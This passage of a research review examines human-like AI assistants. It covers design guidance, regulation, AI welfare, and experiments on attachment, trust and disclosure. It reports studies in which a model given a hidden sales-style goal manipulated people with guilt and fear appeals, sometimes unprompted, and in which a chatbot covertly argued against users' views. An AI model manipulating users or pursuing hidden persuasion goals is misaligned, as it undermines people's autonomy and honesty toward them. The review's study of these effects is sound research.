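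Xiao and colleagues sort cues into four kinds: perceptual, such as a face; linguistic, such as the word "I"; behavioural, such as taking the initiative; and cognitive, such as signs of reasoning or empathy. They argue that cues work when they match the system's abilities, its purpose and the user's culture. A realistic avatar on a weak system is likely to disappoint users. The hedge "maybe" can sound polite to Americans and evasive to Koreans. They recommend friendly avatars for children's learning but not for government services, and conversational language in education but not in finance. They also want users to be able to adjust how human-like a system is.

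This guidance is more practical than Chapter 10's, and a design team could use it immediately. It also exposes a weakness in the chapter's procedure. Developers are meant to weigh benefits against harms, but the chapter describes the harms in far more detail. The wider report is less one-sided. Gabriel and colleagues list emotional support and encouragement among the opportunities of human-like assistants, if developers protect users' choice and consent, and they suggest that warm, friendly education assistants could motivate students.

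Akbulut and colleagues could best reply that matching cues to abilities solves only part of the problem. It should reduce misplaced trust and disappointment, but an assistant that is as attentive and capable as it seems may be the easiest kind to become attached to, and attachment can cause harm even when the user's trust is well placed. The disagreement is sharpest over mental health, where Xiao and colleagues recommend displays of empathy and Akbulut and colleagues find their main example of overreliance. Giving users control might not help either, since a lonely user may well choose the warmest setting.

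Judging cues by their effectiveness raises a similar problem. Xiao and colleagues often count greater trust and engagement as success, but the chapter treats both as possible steps towards harm. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge the risks of over-reliance and manipulation. They also acknowledge that they ran no user studies and assumed a degree of control over cues that designers may lack. Their framework is a set of plausible suggestions that needs the same long-term evidence as the chapter does.

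The complaint about excessive caution is also disputable. Cheng, DeVrio and colleagues (2025) argue in *I Am the One and Only, Your Cyber BFF* that human-like behaviour remains overlooked and understudied in the development and use of AI. The two complaints could both be correct if there is too little research and most of it is about risk.

### As little human-likeness as possible

Other critics propose stricter limits than the chapter does. *The Precautionary Approach to AI* (2025), an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog, accepts the harms that Akbulut and colleagues list and concludes that AI systems should have only the human-like qualities they need for their core functions. Developers who want to add more would have to show credibly that the feature is beneficial and does not impose undue risk. On this view, ChatGPT can be pleasant to talk to but should not claim to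 be anyone's friend. The essay reports that ChatGPT once denied being capable of friendship, but that by 2025 one of its voice personas answered "Of course we are!" to the same question.

The strongest argument for this position is that human-likeness makes products more appealing, so companies that weigh its benefits and harms themselves are likely to judge it too favorably. Putting the burden of proof on them would counteract that bias.

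The essay also answers the objection that people will learn to live with human-like AI as they have with fiction. A film has clear boundaries and an ending, and a character like Hamlet knows nothing about the person watching, whereas a chatbot adapts to its user and the conversation can go on indefinitely. This is a good reason to doubt that experience with novels and films will protect people, though it does not show that they cannot learn new habits.

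Akbulut and colleagues are closer to this view than their case-by-case procedure suggests, because they too oppose making AI more human-like by default. They could reply that "core function" is too vague a term to base the essay's rule on. A companion chatbot's core function is companionship, so its maker could claim that expressions of affection are necessary. The rule would then be weakest for the products that cause the most concern. A strict rule might also deprive people of support they value, and by the report's standard, restricting users too much for the sake of society is a form of misalignment.

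Another option is for governments, rather than companies, to decide what is acceptable. The University of Sydney's *Evidence shows AI systems are already too much like humans* proposes that governments could require developers to publish a rating of how human-like their systems are, and that legislators could set acceptable levels of risk for particular contexts and age groups. The article draws a comparison with social media, which went largely unregulated until it had done much harm. Ratings would let buyers and regulators compare systems. But Akbulut and colleagues point out that different cues have different effects, and that much depends on the user's reaction. A rating would have to measure those effects, because a count of human-like features could rate a harmless cartoon avatar as more human-like than a text chatbot that makes people feel guilty for leaving.

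Lawmakers have so far concentrated on particular safeguards. California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, passed in 2025, requires operators to tell users they are talking to an AI where a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human. Operators must also have a protocol for dealing with suicidal users and, at least every three hours, remind users they know to be minors to take a break. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules that proposed a reminder for all users after two hours of continuous use. These measures resemble the report's suggestions of notices, crisis referrals and prompts after long sessions, and they leave companies considerable freedom over how human-like to make their products.

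### Whether an assistant's needs could be real

The positions so far all concern how human-likeness affects people. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues consider the interests of AI systems themselves. They argue there is a realistic possibility that some systems will soon be conscious, or able to set and pursue goals in a way that gives them morally important interests. They do not claim that current systems have such interests, but they think nobody can confidently rule this out for systems in the near future. They therefore argue that companies should acknowledge the issue, assess their systems for signs of consciousness or this kind of agency, and prepare policies in advance.

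This conflicts with an assumption of the report. Akbulut and colleagues describe users who make sacrifices for an assistant as meeting needs "that are not real". Gabriel and colleagues include the assistant among their four parties but assume that it has no moral standing, noting that how an AI might acquire such standing is a separate debate. If the assumption were wrong, their list of failures would be incomplete, because a user or developer could wrong the assistant. A user's guilt about neglecting it might also be warranted.

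Akbulut and colleagues could reply that an assistant's talk of loneliness is poor evidence of loneliness. Such talk can come from the training data, and a company can add more to keep users engaged. Even if an assistant had interests, they might be unrelated to the needs it expresses, so a user who stayed up late to comfort it might not be helping it. People who care about AI welfare therefore have their own reason to oppose invented expressions of need, which make any real ones harder to recognise.

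This reply justifies removing the line about loneliness, but it does not justify certainty that no assistant could ever have needs. It also counts against the proposal in *The Precautionary Approach to AI* that chatbots should object when users talk to them as if they were conscious. A more defensible notice would tell users that the assistant is not human and that what it says about its feelings is not reliable evidence that it has any.

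## What experiments show about the disputed claims

Since the chapter appeared, researchers have run several large experiments on modern chatbots, and Akbulut worked on some of these experiments. They test separate steps by which human-like features could lead to harm.

### Seeing an assistant as human-like

In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) introduced AnthroBench, an automated test that counts human-like behaviours in a chatbot's replies. Three of the chapter's five authors worked on it. The test covers 14 behaviours in four categories: claims to be a person (which include saying "I"), claims to have a body, expressions of inner states, and relationship-building, such as showing empathy.

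The team wrote 120 opening prompts, such as "What was your favourite thing to do as a child?", and adapted each one to two scenarios in each of four areas: friendship, life coaching, career development and general planning. That made 960 conversations per model, each five turns long. One language model played the user and three others judged the replies. A behaviour counted as present if two of the three judges found it.

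They tested four models from 2024 (Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large) and found that they behaved similarly. Each model used first-person pronouns such as "I" in more than half of its messages, and validated the user in more than half. Human-like behaviour was most frequent in the friendship conversations. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the first turn, so a developer who checks only opening replies would miss many of them.

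Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether these behaviours affect people by having 1,101 adults talk for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, one prompted to show many of the behaviours and the other to show few. On a five-point scale of human-likeness, participants gave the first an average of 4.0 and the second 3.25. Because participants were assigned at random, this is good evidence that the behaviours make an assistant seem more human-like. The study does not identify which behaviours matter, since the prompts changed them all together, and it measured neither trust nor harm. The version prompted to show few of the behaviours also scored above the middle of the scale, so an assistant with only the human-like qualities it needs, which *The Precautionary Approach to AI* recommends, may still seem fairly human.

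The effect seems less dependable outside the English-speaking world. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, a trial with 2,400 people in six countries, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) varied a chatbot's warmth and its presentation, such as a human name, emojis and uneven response times. Together these changes raised ratings of human-likeness by about 0.4 on a five-point scale. In the country results, the increase was significant in Brazil, Germany and the United States but not in Egypt, India or Japan, although the abstract describes it as reliable in all six. With about 100 people per version in each country, the trial may have been too small to detect an effect in those three.

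Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also found a reason to be careful with such ratings. In an earlier survey of 1,100 people in ten countries, 75% rated a chatbot as conscious when a questionnaire asked about it, but fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness when explaining in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not. They talked about how well the conversation flowed and how fast the replies came, neither of which is in the chapter's table of features.

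### Trust, attachment and dependence

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tested trust with a game in which participants decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot, with a real incentive to choose well. People who had talked to the most human-like version entrusted about the same amount as those who had talked to the least human-like one, and the sample was large enough to rule out anything more than a small difference. People wrote more to the human-like version but did not think it was more competent or intelligent, which may be why they did not trust it more.

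This result counts against any claim that human-likeness raises trust by itself. It is weaker evidence against the chapter's account, in which trust grows through repeated contact, because these participants had one short chat about everyday matters such as food. The average also hides differences between countries. Brazilians reported more trust in a more human-like chatbot, while Japanese participants reported less when the chatbot had a human-like presentation without the warmth.

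The best test of attachment so far is a four-week trial with 2,028 British adults, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). It comes close to the comparison needed in a case like Graham's, between people whose assistants differ only in manner. Kirk and colleagues adjusted a single model, Llama-3.1-70B, with a steering vector, a fixed pattern that researchers add to a model's internal activity to strengthen a trait or subtract to weaken it. This gave them five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, claimed experiences and showed an interest in the user. Each participant talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers randomly assigned participants to discuss either personal and emotional topics or British politics.

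Participants were sadder when conversations with the relationship-seeking versions ended, by 6 points out of 100. The other differences, also in points out of 100, were as follows:

| Measure | Relationship-seeking versus relationship-avoiding AI | Emotional versus political topics |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |
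| Feeling understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Reliance on it | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort in sharing personal information | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | +7.5 |

A human-like manner increases attachment, as the chapter predicts, but what people talked about had roughly three times as much effect on reliance as how the AI talked. People could still come to rely on an assistant with a flat, impersonal style if they talk to it about their troubles. A third of the participants had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year, mostly general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, so the finding is not only about companion chatbots.

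Participants became most attached to a moderately relationship-seeking model, and attachment fell when the model was extremely relationship-seeking. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was somewhat less relationship-seeking than the one that produced the most attachment, and that models had been moving towards that level since 2023. Toning down an extremely affectionate companion could therefore make users more attached to it.

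The trial also provides evidence on whether these effects fade with familiarity, as Heyselaar's work on politeness to computers would suggest. The effect on enjoyment did fade. Participants at first found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth session. Sadness at parting grew over the same weeks, and grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions, though most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less, which is at most an early warning sign of dependence. They calculate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, one more would show this pattern.

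Several results were unexpected. At the end, 44% of participants chose to spend time saying goodbye to their AI, but people with relationship-seeking versions were no more likely to do so overall. After a month, the two groups did not differ in emotional or social health. This supports neither the idea that warm chatbots harm ordinary users within weeks nor the idea that they benefit them. Access to earlier conversations also had little effect on attachment, although Chapter 11 emphasizes memory. People had the impression that relationship-seeking versions remembered them even when those versions had no record of earlier conversations.

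*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier four-week trial by a team from MIT and OpenAI, had a different result. It assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day by text, in a neutral voice or in an emotionally expressive voice. People who used either voice ended up slightly less emotionally dependent than people who typed, and the difference was largest for the expressive voice, at 0.11 on a five-point scale. The claim that human-likeness breeds dependence would predict the most dependence with the expressive voice. The companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), adds that people who were already highly dependent became less so with the expressive voice than with text.

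There are two reasons to discount this somewhat. The comparison controls for the time people spent with the chatbot, but the voices themselves led people to spend longer, about six minutes a day with the expressive voice against just over four with text. Heavier users were more dependent and lonelier. If an expressive voice makes people dependent by keeping them talking, the adjustment removes that effect. The researchers also first measured dependence after a week of use, so their baseline could already include an early effect. However, heavy use might be a result of loneliness rather than a cause, because nobody assigned people to use the chatbot more. Fang and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, so they can't say whether using one at all made people better or worse off.

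A voice is also different from a relationship-seeking manner. Kirk and colleagues varied how much the model acted like a friend, which is closer to what worries Akbulut and her co-authors, so their result deserves more weight on this point.

### Self-disclosure

The chapter's privacy argument depends on people revealing more to an assistant that seems human. Kirk and colleagues found an effect in that direction, but it was small and only just significant. Participants' average comfort with sharing personal information was 68 out of 100 across all versions, including the cold ones. People seem willing to confide in a chatbot whatever its manner, so making one more impersonal would probably not protect users' privacy much. Here too, the topic mattered more than the chatbot's manner, and the topic's effect more than doubled between the first week and the fourth.

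These figures are participants' own reports of how comfortable they felt. A count of what they actually told the machine, about their debts for example, might look different.

The review *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life* notes, however, that people sometimes disclose less to a counselling chatbot when it has human-like characteristics, which fits the earlier evidence on shame.

### Manipulation

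*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated their view of a public policy, an investment or a food supplement on a scale from 0 to 100. They then either read information cards or discussed the topic with Gemini 3 Pro, Google's own model, for at least five turns. Both the cards and the model favoured one side. The researchers gave two versions of the model a hidden goal. They told one to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear. They didn't mention tactics to the other and told it not to deceive. Afterwards participants could act on their views, for instance by donating part of their bonus payment.

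The researchers counted manipulative tactics in the policy conversations. The model used at least one in 30.3% of its replies when told to, and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. The second figure is more worrying because a company could set a sales target for an assistant without asking it to manipulate anyone.

However, more manipulation did not reliably lead to more influence. On policy, both versions of the model generally influenced people more than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two versions. On investments, the manipulative version did better on one of four measures. On supplements, the version with only a hidden goal was worse than the cards at strengthening views people already leaned towards. Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change in belief, and disparaging other people with more. These last results are correlations, and the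 model may have resorted to guilt when a participant was already resisting persuasion.

These experiments don't test manipulation through attachment, which the chapter describes. The researchers varied the model's goals and tactics but not its human-likeness, and each participant had only one conversation with it. A guilt appeal from a stranger may put people off but still work on someone like Graham, after months of evening talks. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues suggest companionship and romance among the settings for future study.

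Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested influence over a longer period. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to an ordinary chatbot, to one that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up, or to an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation shifted it by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 points.

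This should lower estimates of how far a familiar chatbot can steer people without their noticing, though not to zero. The covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to arise, and views on economic policy may be harder to shift in passing than a decision about a loan. The groups also differed in what the chatbot argued, not in how human it seemed.

The large effect of the open conversation suggests that an AI can be highly persuasive without any bond. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems beat championship debaters and professional canvassers, and they attribute the advantage mainly to how much information the AI could produce quickly. Coached experts could match an AI that had to reply at human speed and length, so making the AI more human-like in these respects made it less persuasive. For mass persuasion, friendliness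 may be less of a concern than a rapid supply of facts, some of which the listener has no time to check.

### AI-status notices

The chapter cites 2023 work by Karinshak and colleagues on messages encouraging vaccination as evidence about telling people that they are dealing with an AI. People preferred messages written by GPT-3 to official ones, but thought less of messages labeled as AI-written. This shows that a label can affect how people judge a message, which is different from affecting how much the message persuades them.

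Later experiments suggest that labeling a message as AI-generated often doesn't make it less persuasive. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies. The messages changed their views by almost 10 points regardless of whether the label named an AI or a human expert, although most participants believed the label.

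A notice that they are talking to an AI can even make people easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people debated questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They tended to think an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in disputing it. *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, from the Stanford Graduate School of Business, describes related experiments by Tormala and colleagues in which people were more open to an opposing political view when they believed it came from an AI. That openness is welcome if the argument is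 sound, but it is not the protection people usually expect from a notice.

Warning people about the AI's purpose may work better than telling them it is an AI, though the results conflict. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI argued with people who believed conspiracy theories. Their belief fell by about 9 points even when they were told beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them, and the warning did not detectably weaken the effect. The effect depended on the AI's use of facts and counterarguments. By contrast, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning before the conversation gave people some protection. The wording or the subject could explain the difference. Ideally, a warning would weaken bad arguments and leave good ones alone, and both results are compatible with such a warning.

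These experiments are all about persuasion, but the laws requiring reminders on companion chatbots are largely about attachment. Linnea Laestadius, who led the study of Replika users' posts, and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in February 2026 that such reminders may do nothing for people who knowingly sought out a chatbot, and could add to the distress of those who are already isolated. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their argument. The Replika user who wrote that "she's not real" had no false belief for a reminder to correct, and a person with nobody else to talk to might mainly find it painful to be reminded every few hours. Their article is an opinion piece, not a trial, and according to Michigan State University (2026), they want researchers to find out how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording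 is best. They accept that reminders can be useful in some contexts.

Akbulut and colleagues consider anthropomorphic perceptions largely involuntary, and Ibrahim and colleagues broadly agree, which is another reason to expect little from notices. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues told everyone in their survey that they were talking to a chatbot, and 68% still rated it as human-like. The figure might have been higher without the notice, but the survey did not test this. A post on the Uehiro Oxford Institute's blog expresses doubt that even well-designed warnings can overcome the tendency. There is stronger evidence for changing how the assistant behaves, since the more restrained prompt in the AnthroBench experiment lowered ratings by three quarters of a point.
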